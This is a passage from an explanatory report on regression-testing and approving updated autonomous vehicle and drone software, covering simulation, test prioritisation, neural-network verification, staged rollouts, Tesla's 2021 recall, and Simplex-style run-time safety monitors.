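Newer open-loop scores also account for safety, for example by checking whether the planned path would hit anything. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, these scores can track closed-loop results better than plain distance errors do, but they still rank some systems in the wrong order. Ranking mistakes are especially harmful in regression testing, where the purpose is to learn whether a new version is better or worse than the previous one.

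### Traffic that does not react

A common compromise is to simulate the tested car and its sensors while other road users repeat their recorded movements, as *DriveE2E* (2025) does. The traffic is realistic because real people produced it, and every version faces the same situation, but the other road users don't react to the tested car.

Suppose the recorded car drove at 12 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind it. The new version detects a ball rolling towards the road and sensibly slows to 10 metres per second. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed of 12, closes the gap by 2 metres every second, and hits the tested car after 7.5 seconds, whereas a real driver would have braked. *AETHER* (2026) found that replay systematically attributes collisions like this to the tested software, although the simulation caused them.

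Replay can also make a new version look safer than it is. If a driver slowed down to let the recorded car merge, the replayed driver will slow down at the same moment even if the new version merges much more aggressively.

The alternative is to control the other road users with programs that respond to the tested car. *AETHER* simulates vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists this way, and it generates camera and lidar data for positions that the recording car never occupied. The simulated road users then have to behave like real ones, and *DriveE2E* warns that such models may be unstable or unrealistic.

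### Checking the simulator against reality

In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), practitioners named the difference between simulated and real tests as a main concern. Most still rely on closed-loop simulation before deployment because physical tests are expensive and complex. The maker therefore needs to know how far to trust its simulator. One way to find out is a track test, in which engineers fly the same manoeuvre in the simulator and over a test field, with dummies in place of people, and compare the results.

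For example, suppose the simulator predicts that the drone stops within 20.4 metres from a speed of 12 metres per second, but in 30 real flights it needs 21.6 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The simulator therefore underestimates the stopping distance by 1.2 metres, give or take about 0.2, and the engineers can allow for that. But they have checked only the braking, at one speed and in that day's wind. The result is no evidence that a simulated washing line is as hard to detect as a real one.

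Engineers have to compare a simulator with reality part by part. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of such comparisons, looks separately at simulated and real scenes, sensing and control. The measures include perception performance, the similarity of sensor data and how closely the paths match. The review does not assume that a test with more physical parts is better evidence. Flying a real drone in an empty hangar, with simulated people added to its camera image, tests its motors well but is a poor way to find out whether it can detect people.

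For regression testing, the simulator mainly has to get the difference between two versions right. If it underestimates the stopping distance of both by 1.2 metres, the error cancels out. However, the comparison will be distorted if the new version relies on something the simulator renders badly. For example, if retraining teaches the network to find wires by their glint in the sun and the simulator renders no glint, the new version will look worse than it is. The maker should therefore repeat some of the comparison between simulation and reality for every retrained version.

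### Choosing tests by how nearly the old version failed

Simulating every scenario for every model of vehicle can take days. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) propose running the most revealing tests first and skipping some of the others. Their tool, CRISP, relies on saved data about how close the old version came to failing each test.

The trial covered two simulated driver-assistance functions. Adaptive cruise control had to keep the vehicle at least 20 metres behind the one ahead, and lane keeping had to keep it within one metre of the centre line. The 224 tests used seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck, and 22 driving scenarios, 12 of them copied from real roads. The tests took 59 hours to run, and the old software passed them all.

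CRISP gives each test a margin, which measures how close the run came to breaking the requirement. If the vehicle must stay at least 20 metres behind the one ahead and the smallest gap during the run was 25 metres, the margin is 5 metres. After an update, CRISP runs the tests with the smallest margins first, because a slightly worse controller should fail those first.

Bombarda and colleagues then made five updates that damaged the software, such as one that limited the cruise control to 10% of its braking force. CRISP needed three tests on average to reach the first failure, compared with about five for a random order. An older method based on sudden jumps in the signals needed 1.6, but CRISP placed the failing tests earlier overall. On a scale where a random order scores about 0.5 and higher is better, CRISP scored 0.74 and the older method 0.69.

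CRISP can also skip tests. For each scenario, it compares the old margins of the seven vehicles. If they differ by less than a threshold the engineers choose, it tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin and assumes the other six would give the same result. On a simulated stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by only 0.94, so CRISP tested only the pickup truck.

With the highest threshold, which skips the most tests, the results were as follows:

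| Update | Tests that fail | Failures found | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: 10% of braking force | 46 | 39 | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| Cruise control: shorter following distance, weaker braking | 23 | 22 | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| Lane keeping: 10% of steering | 33 | 27 | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| Lane keeping: looks 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 | 8 | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| Lane keeping: underestimates curves ahead | 7 | 7 | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |

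On average, CRISP saved 3.3 hours and found 78.8% of the failures. A failure counts as found even if CRISP skipped the test, as long as the vehicle standing in for it failed.

The reported test times are harder to trust than the failure counts. Bombarda and colleagues write that the highest threshold leaves one vehicle per scenario and that all the tests take about the same time. Running one test in seven should then save about 86% of the time, but the reported savings are below a third. The times for the two functions also add up to about 24 hours, well short of 59.

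If one failed test is enough to stop a release, CRISP would have stopped all five updates, including the one for which it missed 17 of 25 failures. But these updates were badly broken. A real regression might make only one vehicle fail in one scenario, and if CRISP found such failures at the same average rate, it would miss about one bad update in five. Missed failures can also lead to incomplete repairs, because engineers who fix the problem they saw in the pickup truck may leave another in the sports car, which they never tested.

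Bombarda and colleagues add the condition that the update must preserve the relationship between the old margins and the new behaviour. The shorter following distance weakened this relationship, and CRISP then needed nine tests to reach the first failure, compared with about three in a random order. Retraining a network could easily break the relationship altogether. The maker could check by running a few randomly chosen tests on version 13 and seeing whether ranking them by margin gives roughly the same order as before.

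The ranking is useful even if engineers run every test, because they find failures sooner. Skipping tests is harder to justify for a safety-critical release. Bombarda and colleagues found that a low threshold missed no failures for cruise control, but they found no setting that worked as well for lane keeping. Simulations can also run in parallel, so 59 hours of simulation on one computer would take about three hours on twenty.

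### Reusing an old proof

The maker may also have mathematical proofs about version 12's neural network. These do not carry over to new weights, as the small speed controller showed. The way the verifier found them can still be useful, because a branch-and-bound verifier spends much of its time finding which cases it must split.

The earlier example was y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1 and a limit of 1.5 on y. The verifier couldn't prove the limit over the whole range, so it split the range at zero. If retraining multiplies the first term by 1.1, an incremental verifier starts with the two halves and finds that y is at most 1.1 in one and 1 in the other, which takes two calculations instead of three. It uses the new weights for both, so the new proof is as sound as one made from scratch.

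*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that does this for whole trees of cases. IVAN also drops splits that helped little the first time and favours those that helped most. It was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, a proof that had taken 75.5 seconds took 1.7 seconds. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons.

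These figures come from networks whose weights had only been rounded to fewer bits, and the gains shrank as the rounding became coarser. On ACAS Xu, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast with 16-bit weights but 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit ones. Ugare and colleagues then changed every weight at random. IVAN was still faster on all five networks they tried with changes of 2%, but with changes of 10% it was slower than starting from scratch on four of them, because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

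The IVAN paper describes even the 2% change as larger overall than what fine-tuning usually causes, which is encouraging for small updates. But it does not test IVAN on retrained networks, so it is unknown how much IVAN would help a maker who adds 500 photographs of washing lines.

Other methods reuse work across verification queries on the same network. They could save time once version 13 exists, for example when the maker wants to prove the same property for hundreds of images. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method that stores the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs the verifier has already ruled out, which makes verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

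*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates, which are ranges of values partway through a network from which the verifier has already completed the proof. If a new question leads to values inside a template, the verifier can stop there. If the template comes after the third of seven equal layers and 80% of questions lead to values inside it, the verifier avoids 0.8 × 4/7, or 46%, of the work. If only 10% do, it avoids 6%, and making and checking the templates may take more work than they save. Das and colleagues found that the share of questions that templates cover varies widely between networks, and that templates are sometimes very unlikely to help. Their tool, which predicts when templates are worthwhile, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier way of using them.

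### Proving that two versions agree

Engineers often lack a specification for a neural network, but they can compare a new version with the old one. Differential verification tries to prove that the two versions give nearly the same output for every input in some range.

Ordinary verifiers are bad at bounding the difference between two versions of a neural network because they analyze each version separately. Suppose the old network computes 2·ReLU(x), the new one computes 2.1·ReLU(x), and x lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary verifier finds that the old output lies between 0 and 2 and the new one between 0 and 2.1, so it can only show that they differ by at most 2.1. A differential verifier tracks the difference itself, 0.1·ReLU(x), and shows that it never exceeds 0.1. *ReluDiff* (2020), which presented an early tool of this kind, reported that leading verifiers of the time struggled to prove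 even that two identical networks were the same.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, tested a newer tool, VeryDiff, on networks that had been pruned (had some neurons or weights removed) and, in many cases, trained further. On 306 questions about pruned ACAS Xu networks, VeryDiff proved in 150 cases that the outputs of the original and pruned networks stayed within a set tolerance of each other, and found counterexamples in 153. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN found proofs in 121 cases and counterexamples in 150. VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast on the questions that both tools settled. The largest networks tested had three layers of 1,024 neurons.

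However, two networks with similar scores can still make different decisions when a score lies close to the threshold for braking. Tracking the difference between two networks did not help VeryDiff prove that they always choose the same answer, and it slightly slowed the tool down. Teuber and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement, that the new network must give the same answer wherever the old one's confidence was high, for example at least 90%.

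On this weaker question, VeryDiff was typically 324.5 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. That figure covers only the few questions where both tools could prove agreement, all on networks of 40 to 160 neurons that sort particle collisions. Of 1,600 questions, VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 and found real disagreements in 1,427. Many of these disagreements were to be expected because pruning had cut the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to below 50%. VeryDiff's speed advantage was smaller when the weights had changed more or the networks had more layers.

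A maker usually retrains a network to change its behaviour, so a proof that the old and new versions always agree would mean that the update had not changed it. The confidence rule does not fully solve this problem, because the old version may have been confidently wrong about washing lines, and every correction would then count as a disagreement. The counterexamples may be more useful than the proofs, because each one is an input on which the versions differ, and an engineer can use it to judge whether version 13 has improved or regressed.

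### Flying silently beside the old version

A new version that passes these tests has still not been tested on today's streets. In shadow mode, version 13 runs on the drone alongside version 12 and receives the same live sensor data, but only version 12 controls the motors. The drone records what version 13 would have done. Tesla announced in 2016 that it would use this method to count how often its software would have prevented or caused a crash.

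In most shadow-mode data, the old and new versions agree. If they disagree about braking on one flight in 500, a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day produces two such cases a day, few enough for an engineer to watch each recording. Shadow mode might have exposed the fault in the Waymo release that drove past school buses, since the new software would have commanded the car to move while the old software kept it stopped.

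Unlike a replay of old recordings, shadow mode covers current conditions and runs on the real hardware, so it can also reveal that version 13 is too slow for the drone's computer. Shadow mode needs enough computing power for both versions, and the maker has to make sure the silent version cannot delay the live one.

But shadow mode is still open-loop. If version 13 would turn left at a tree and version 12 turns right, the test doesn't show what would have happened on the left. From then on, version 13 gets sensor data only from version 12's route. A long record of agreement is therefore good evidence that the two versions react alike when version 12 is flying, but weaker evidence of where version 13 would take the drone by itself.

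### How much driving it takes to notice harm

Eventually the new version has to take control. In a staged release, the maker sends it to a small part of the fleet first and widens the release only if its record is acceptable. This exposes fewer people to a bad version. The maker also hopes to notice any problem before widening the release, but whether it does depends on how often the harm occurs.

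Suppose a type of crash normally happens once per million miles, and a new version of a car's software doubles the rate. Let m be the number of crashes expected at the old rate over the miles driven so far. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √m. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the company should raise the alarm when the count exceeds m + 1.645√m.

A version with double the rate will average 2m crashes, with a standard deviation of √(2m). To have an 80% chance of catching it, the company needs

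2m − 0.842√(2m) = m + 1.645√m.

Dividing by √m gives √m = 1.645 + 0.842√2 ≈ 2.84, so m is about 8 and the company needs about 8 million miles. An exact calculation gives about 9 million, because crashes come in whole numbers.

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would take two weeks to cover 8 million. But if only 5% of the cars have the new version, they drive 200,000 miles a week and need 40 weeks:

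| Change in the crash rate | Miles needed | Time with 5% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% higher | 29 million | Nearly 3 years |
| Doubled | 8 million | 40 weeks |
| 10 times higher | 300,000 | 10 days |
| 100 times higher | 16,000 | Half a day |

The last two rows use exact calculations, because the approximation fails for such small counts.

A short first stage is therefore good at catching blunders, but nearly useless for detecting a moderate rise in rare harms. A version with double the crash rate would have a 67% chance of causing no crashes in one week at 5%. By the 3/p rule, a week without crashes would show only that the crash rate is below 15 per million miles.

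Companies can learn faster by counting events that are more common than crashes, such as hard braking. If hard braking normally happens once per thousand miles, about 8,000 miles are enough to detect a doubling. But a new version can brake hard less often because it fails to detect pedestrians, so companies have to check why the rate changed before treating a drop as evidence of fewer crashes.

For a fair comparison, cars with the new version should also drive in the same places and weather as those that keep the old one. Otherwise, the effects of a rainy fortnight could be mistaken for a regression in the software. Checking the count every day raises the risk of a false alarm above 5%, because that figure applies to a single check. Statisticians have stricter thresholds for repeated checks, but a company may prefer to accept some false alarms because an unnecessary pause usually does much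 less harm than a crash.

### Going back

If the alarm sounds, the maker can stop the release and return the affected drones to version 12, which is called a rollback. A drone can do this quickly if it keeps both versions in separate parts of its memory and switches between them the next time it starts on the ground. Version 12 must still be able to read any maps or settings that version 13 has changed, so the maker should test the rollback as well as the update.

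A rollback to version 12 also brings back the faults that version 13 fixed. If version 12 sometimes hits washing lines and version 13 sometimes brakes for no reason, the maker may be better off keeping version 13 and banning flights over gardens until a newer version is ready.

### Tesla's release of October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners in its early-access programme for "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. Tesla's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

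Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a correction, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. On Tuesday Tesla decided to recall the 11,704 affected vehicles. When it filed the report on Friday, all but 17 had the corrected software, and it knew of no crashes or injuries.

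The problem began when two chips lost communication as a car woke from a power-saving mode in which one of them sleeps. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less regularly than they should have. This could make the software calculate false speeds for nearby vehicles, and the car braked for a collision that was not going to happen.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that such problems were to be expected with beta software because it is "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA" (NDTV, 2021). That is true in general, but it is a weak excuse here because the fault arose when a parked car woke up, which is an ordinary event. A simulator that starts every test with both chips running would miss the fault, and so would a replay of recorded drives. Leaving a few company cars parked overnight with sleep mode on might well have revealed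 it.

The limited release kept the faulty version from most Tesla owners. But reports arrived so quickly that a much smaller first group would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, and Tesla's report mentions no earlier stage. The response added a risk by leaving cars without automatic emergency braking until the correction arrived. Unlike the drivers, the people in the cars behind them had not chosen to take part in a test of beta software.

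Updates still cause problems. Bombarda and colleagues mention a recent over-the-air update from Jeep after which vehicles lost drive power, and one from Tesla that often disabled Autopilot.

Waymo described a more gradual procedure in 2017. It tested new software in simulation and on a closed course, then on a few cars that had to complete a set route safely, before sending it to the whole fleet. Its recent releases have also rolled out over days or weeks. The gradual rollout did not contain the school-bus fault of August 2025, because most of the fleet already had the software when the first known case occurred.

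## A fixed safety monitor around changing software

Testing each new version thoroughly is expensive, and some failures are too rare for any affordable test to find. Engineers have therefore proposed putting a safety monitor around the changing software. The monitor is a separate, usually simpler subsystem that detects danger and overrides the main controller. The maker of the delivery drone would verify the monitor once and could then replace version 12 of the software with version 13 while keeping the same monitor. This works for dangers that the monitor provably handles whatever the controller does, but a new version can make the unchanged monitor less effective against other dangers.

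### The Simplex architecture

Many of these designs follow the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that is not fully verified with a simple backup that is. A verified decision module chooses which one controls the machine. *S3A* (2012) notes that Simplex can support safe upgrades of the complex controller, and that engineers had already used it in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

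*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the two concepts that the switching rule uses. A state of the machine is admissible if it breaks no safety condition. It is recoverable if the backup could take over and keep every later state admissible. For example, a drone that must stay at least three metres from people is in an admissible state when it is five metres from someone. But if it is flying towards them at 12 metres per second, it can't stop in time, so the state is not recoverable.

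Suppose the person is standing still and the backup simply brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Ignoring any delay before the brakes act, a drone flying at speed v towards a person d metres away is in a recoverable state if

d ≥ 3 + v²/(2 × 4).

At 12 metres per second, that means at least 21 metres. Ten times a second, the decision module works out what would happen if the drone obeyed the complex controller for the next tenth of a second and the backup braked from then on:

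| Distance now | Command at 12 m/s | Distance after 0.1 s | Distance then needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 m | Speed up at 3 m/s² | 21.3 m | 21.9 m | Backup brakes |
| 22.5 m | Hold speed | 21.3 m | 21.0 m | Allow |
| 21.3 m | Hold speed | 20.1 m | 21.0 m | Backup brakes |

In the last row, the drone stops 3.3 metres from the person. The rule keeps the drone safe because the drone starts in a recoverable state and the decision module allows a command only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the backup takes over while the drone can still stop in time. This reasoning does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so it holds for version 13 as well as version 12.

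The backup can return control once the danger has passed. In an experiment in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a push disturbed a system controlled by a neural network. The monitor switched to the backup, which brought the system back to a safe state, and the network then resumed control. If the backup returns control too early, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering.

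The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is complex, and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. On some F-16 fighters, the pilot fills the role of the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an automatic system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

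### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, standardizes this approach for aircraft, mainly drones. It calls the approach run-time assurance because the protection operates during flight. The untrusted part is the "complex function", which may be a neural network or a commercial product whose source code the designer has never seen.

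Four trusted components surround the changing software. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor watches for unsafe conditions, one or more recovery functions can take over, and a switch passes on the commands of whichever function the monitor selects. Designers set an outer limit the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it. For example, a drone with a ceiling of 120 metres might switch to its recovery function at 110. The gap has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

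The trusted components need whatever level of assurance the aircraft's safety assessment requires. According to ASTM, one benefit of run-time assurance is that designers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of that function.

F3269 defines coverage as the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one recovery function can deal with it. Suppose the drone's monitor works only below 60 metres and its one recovery function is to land, which is safe only over open ground. The coverage is then flight below 60 metres over open ground. Flight over rooftops is outside the coverage, even where the monitor works, because the drone can't land there safely. F3269 forbids relying on the system outside its coverage.

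Researchers who measure how well monitors perform define coverage differently, as the share of dangerous situations let through by the controller that the monitor detects and resolves. The word has that meaning from here on.

### A test pilot against the software

In September 2024, a human pilot at Edwards Air Force Base in California deliberately tried to fly a modified F-16 past limits that software was enforcing. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe the results of 14 tests over five flights. Their software, Guardrails, does not switch abruptly between controllers. It blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

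command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

Guardrails chooses λ by predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over immediately and finding the smallest safety margin h along that path. It sets λ = e^(−βh), where β determines how early Guardrails intervenes. λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 when no margin is left, which gives the backup full control.

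The aircraft stayed between its altitude floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it kept out of forbidden airspace even when the pilot tried to roll towards it. It exceeded its 4 g limit, but only by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the commanded acceleration, but the aircraft overshot the command. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down, and Guardrails began to intervene further from the floor than necessary.

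Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. A pilot trying to break the limits is a good stand-in for a badly behaved new version, but 14 tests are few. A system that failed 19% of such tests would still have a 5% chance of passing all 14. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof, but it applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point with no wind. The g-limit overshoots show that the real aircraft does not match this model exactly.

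Similar methods work on smaller machines. An earlier version of Guardrails stopped a quadrotor drone travelling at over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual fence. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that can choose among several backup manoeuvres. Its developers tried it on a rover driving among pedestrians. NVIDIA sells car makers a similar pairing, DRIVE AV, which it describes as a safety-certified driving system alongside an end-to-end neural network.

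### Why makers would like to assess the parts separately

Let H be the number of hazards, meaning dangerous situations that the controller lets through, per million kilometres. If the monitor's coverage is c, the accident rate is

A = H × (1 − c).

With 100 hazards per million kilometres and 95% coverage, there are 100 × 0.05 = 5 accidents per million kilometres. To estimate this rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a company that counted only accidents would need about 96 of them, or 19 million kilometres of driving. If it measured the hazard rate H and the coverage c separately, it would need about 190 hazards, or 2 million kilometres of driving, and around 3,650 simulated hazards to test the monitor.

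The saving would be even more useful after an update. The monitor has not changed, so the company could apparently reuse the old coverage figure and measure only the new controller's hazard rate.

### A safer controller can make a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution illusory in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A monitor's coverage is an average over the hazards that a particular controller produces, so it can change when the controller does.

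Suppose a car's monitor always prevents an accident when the car follows another vehicle too closely, but only half the time when the car passes a parked van too fast and a child steps out. An update teaches the car to keep its distance but also makes it pass parked vans a little faster. Per million kilometres, the result might be:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 90 | 24 |
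| Passing parked vans too fast | 10 | 16 |
| All hazards | 100 | 40 |
| Coverage | 95% | 80% |
| Accidents | 5 | 8 |

Without the monitor, version 2 would have 40 accidents compared with version 1's 100, but with the monitor it is more dangerous than version 1. A company that reused the monitor's coverage figure from version 1 would predict 40 × 0.05 = 2 accidents, a quarter of the true number.

Coverage can fall without an increase in accidents. If version 2 had reduced the close-following hazards to 30 and left the other 10 unchanged, coverage would have fallen to 87.5%, but there would still have been five accidents. As long as the monitor handles each kind of hazard as well as before, accidents can increase only if the update makes some kind of hazard more common. The company therefore needs to count each kind separately, as it does with negative flips.

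### The simulated test

Terrosi and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to test whether this could happen in practice. Their controller was a single end-to-end neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The monitor used hand-written code and a separate lidar sensor to track objects ahead, and braked when one was too close for the car's speed. They saved the network at five points in its training, called checkpoints, and tested each one in the same 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four sets of random events.

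Terrosi and colleagues recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed the same actions with it on. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash and checked whether it prevented the crash. Driving each route again with the monitor on would have made the comparison unfair, because an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same hazard.

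The clearest reversal is between the second and fifth checkpoints. The crash rates are per kilometre:

| Traffic | Crash rate without monitor | Coverage | Crash rate with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

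At every traffic level, the later controller crashed less often than the earlier one without the monitor, but more often with it. Averaged over the four levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174. Reusing the second checkpoint's coverage would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The monitor still made every version of the controller safer than it would have been alone. The comparison also skips two checkpoints at which the controller was worse than at the second. Between consecutive checkpoints, the car became less safe as the controller became safer only once, from the third to the fourth in traffic with twice as many pedestrians. Each figure is based on up to 600 drives, so the drop in coverage is too large to be due to chance, but the small increase in crashes in normal traffic could be due to chance.

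The simulated car was also far worse than any car on the road, crashing about once every 3.4 km without the monitor even at its best. Terrosi and colleagues say that their experiment proves such reversals can happen but does not show how common they are in real vehicles. They conclude that engineers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part, which is work the fixed monitor was supposed to save.

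### Guarantees that hold for any controller

This objection does not apply to the drone that brakes for a standing person. Its decision module can stop it in time whatever the complex controller commands, so coverage of that hazard is 100% for every version. Changing the mix of hazards makes no difference if the monitor handles all of them. Proving that a simple braking rule stops the drone in time is also far easier than proving properties of version 13's neural network.

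Even the backup need not be simple enough to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that verification with checks while the machine is running. The machine stores a plan that has passed the check, replaces it only when another plan passes, and follows the stored plan if no new one passes in time. In simulated groups of F-16s, this provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands. The maker could update the backup too, as long as the checking program stayed the same and remained correct.

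*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) covers the case where the maker is only fairly sure that the monitor is perfect. It applies to systems such as the one that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The reactor's primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

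The chance that a complex main system and its simple backup both fail on a demand is at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that the main system fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that the backup is imperfect. This limit assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 1%, the limit is one failure in 100,000 demands, leaving aside random hardware failures. Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs in this way, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.

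This limit does not depend on which situations cause the complex system to fail, so it can still hold after an update. If version 2 of the car's software creates 40 hazards per million kilometres and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the expected number of accidents is at most 0.4 per million kilometres. However, a single failure proves a monitor imperfect. Terrosi's monitor missed at least 24% of hazards in every test, so p_B would be 1 and the formula's limit on accidents would be no lower than the number of hazards.

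### The monitor's model of the world

A guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the world are true. The drone's 21-metre stopping distance assumed that the person was standing still. The drone takes three seconds to stop from 12 metres per second, and in that time someone running towards it at 5 metres per second would cover 15 metres. To allow for runners, the monitor would have to intervene at 36 metres, and even that would not be enough for a fast cyclist. If the designers allow for every possible movement, the drone may hardly be able to fly down a street.

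Driving software has the same problem. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) presents a planner that always keeps a safe fallback path if it starts with one and its predictions cover everywhere other road users could go. In practice, it assumes that they obey traffic rules, so its guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light. Simplex relies on the belief that designers can define the safe region in advance, which *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) calls the "closed world assumption."

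The monitor also needs data on where the person is. F3269 lets it use only checked and trusted data, which is reasonable for speed or altitude. But if only a neural network can detect a washing line, the monitor depends on the kind of component it was meant to guard against. Lidar can help because it measures the distance to an object without recognising it, though it may miss a thin wire.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex from control to perception and lets the learned and safety parts work together. This may be useful, but the more a monitor relies on the learned part's output, the harder it is to justify not reassessing the monitor when the learned part changes.

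The maker can therefore reuse the proof for version 13 wherever the proof's assumptions still hold. For hazards outside the proof, the maker has to run version 13 with the monitor and measure the coverage again.

### Dangers that are not collisions

A monitor can work as designed and still miss a serious mistake that it wasn't designed to detect. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier filters for driving mainly prevent collisions, keep the car in the drivable area and check whether a manoeuvre is possible. If a car drives past a stopped school bus with nothing in its path, a collision monitor would not brake until a child appeared, which may be too late.

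The F-16 tests had a similar gap. The aircraft sometimes lost speed rapidly while Guardrails was enforcing other limits, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. In simulated driving tests, *ShieldNN* (2020) found that a filter with a safety proof almost eliminated collisions with obstacles. But controllers trained with the filter on hit the kerb, which the proof did not cover, more often than those trained without it.

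Designers can add traffic rules to a monitor. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites monitors that check written driving rules against a description of nearby objects and how they relate to one another. To check school bus rules, such a monitor would need to recognise the bus, read its signals and apply the local law. Designers would have to update it when the law changed or the cars entered a new state, and it would probably need a neural network to recognise the signals. Each added rule makes the monitor more useful but makes it harder to verify the monitor once and then leave it unchanged.

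### False alarms

Adding a second system that can intervene reduces failures to act, but Littlewood and Rushby point out that it may also increase unwanted interventions. In Terrosi's simulations, the monitor raised a false alarm in between 0.4% and 1% of safe moments. At ten checks a second, even a 0.5% rate comes to 180 alarms per hour, though many would be repeated alarms about the same object. These alarms did not brake the car in the experiment, so the results leave out accidents that such braking might cause, such as a collision from behind.

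If a monitor causes F false emergency stops per million kilometres and each has a probability r of causing an accident, the accident rate becomes

A = H × (1 − c) + F × r.

Suppose false alarms from the monitor make the car brake needlessly once every 100 km, or 10,000 times per million kilometres, and one in 5,000 of these stops causes an accident. That adds two accidents per million kilometres. For version 2, with 40 hazards over that distance and 80% coverage, the monitor still reduces the total from 40 accidents to 10. But if a much better version creates only two hazards per million kilometres, a monitor with the same coverage and false alarm rate increases the total from 2 accidents to 2.4.

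F can also change after an update. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the monitor brake. The maker could reduce the monitor's sensitivity, but that might lower its coverage and would require verifying the monitor again.

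## How regulators approve a system that keeps changing

The maker of an autonomous machine usually knows far more about a new version than the regulator does, so regulators must decide how much of the maker's judgement to accept. Their rules differ on who decides whether a change is significant, what the maker must show before release, what it must report afterwards, and who can stop or reverse an update.

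### UN Regulation 156 and the update process

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a car maker needs type approval before it can sell a model. An approval authority examines a representative vehicle, often with the help of a testing body called a technical service, and the maker can then sell others of the same type. This process suited cars that didn't change after they were built, but an over-the-air update can change how an approved car behaves a month after it leaves the factory.

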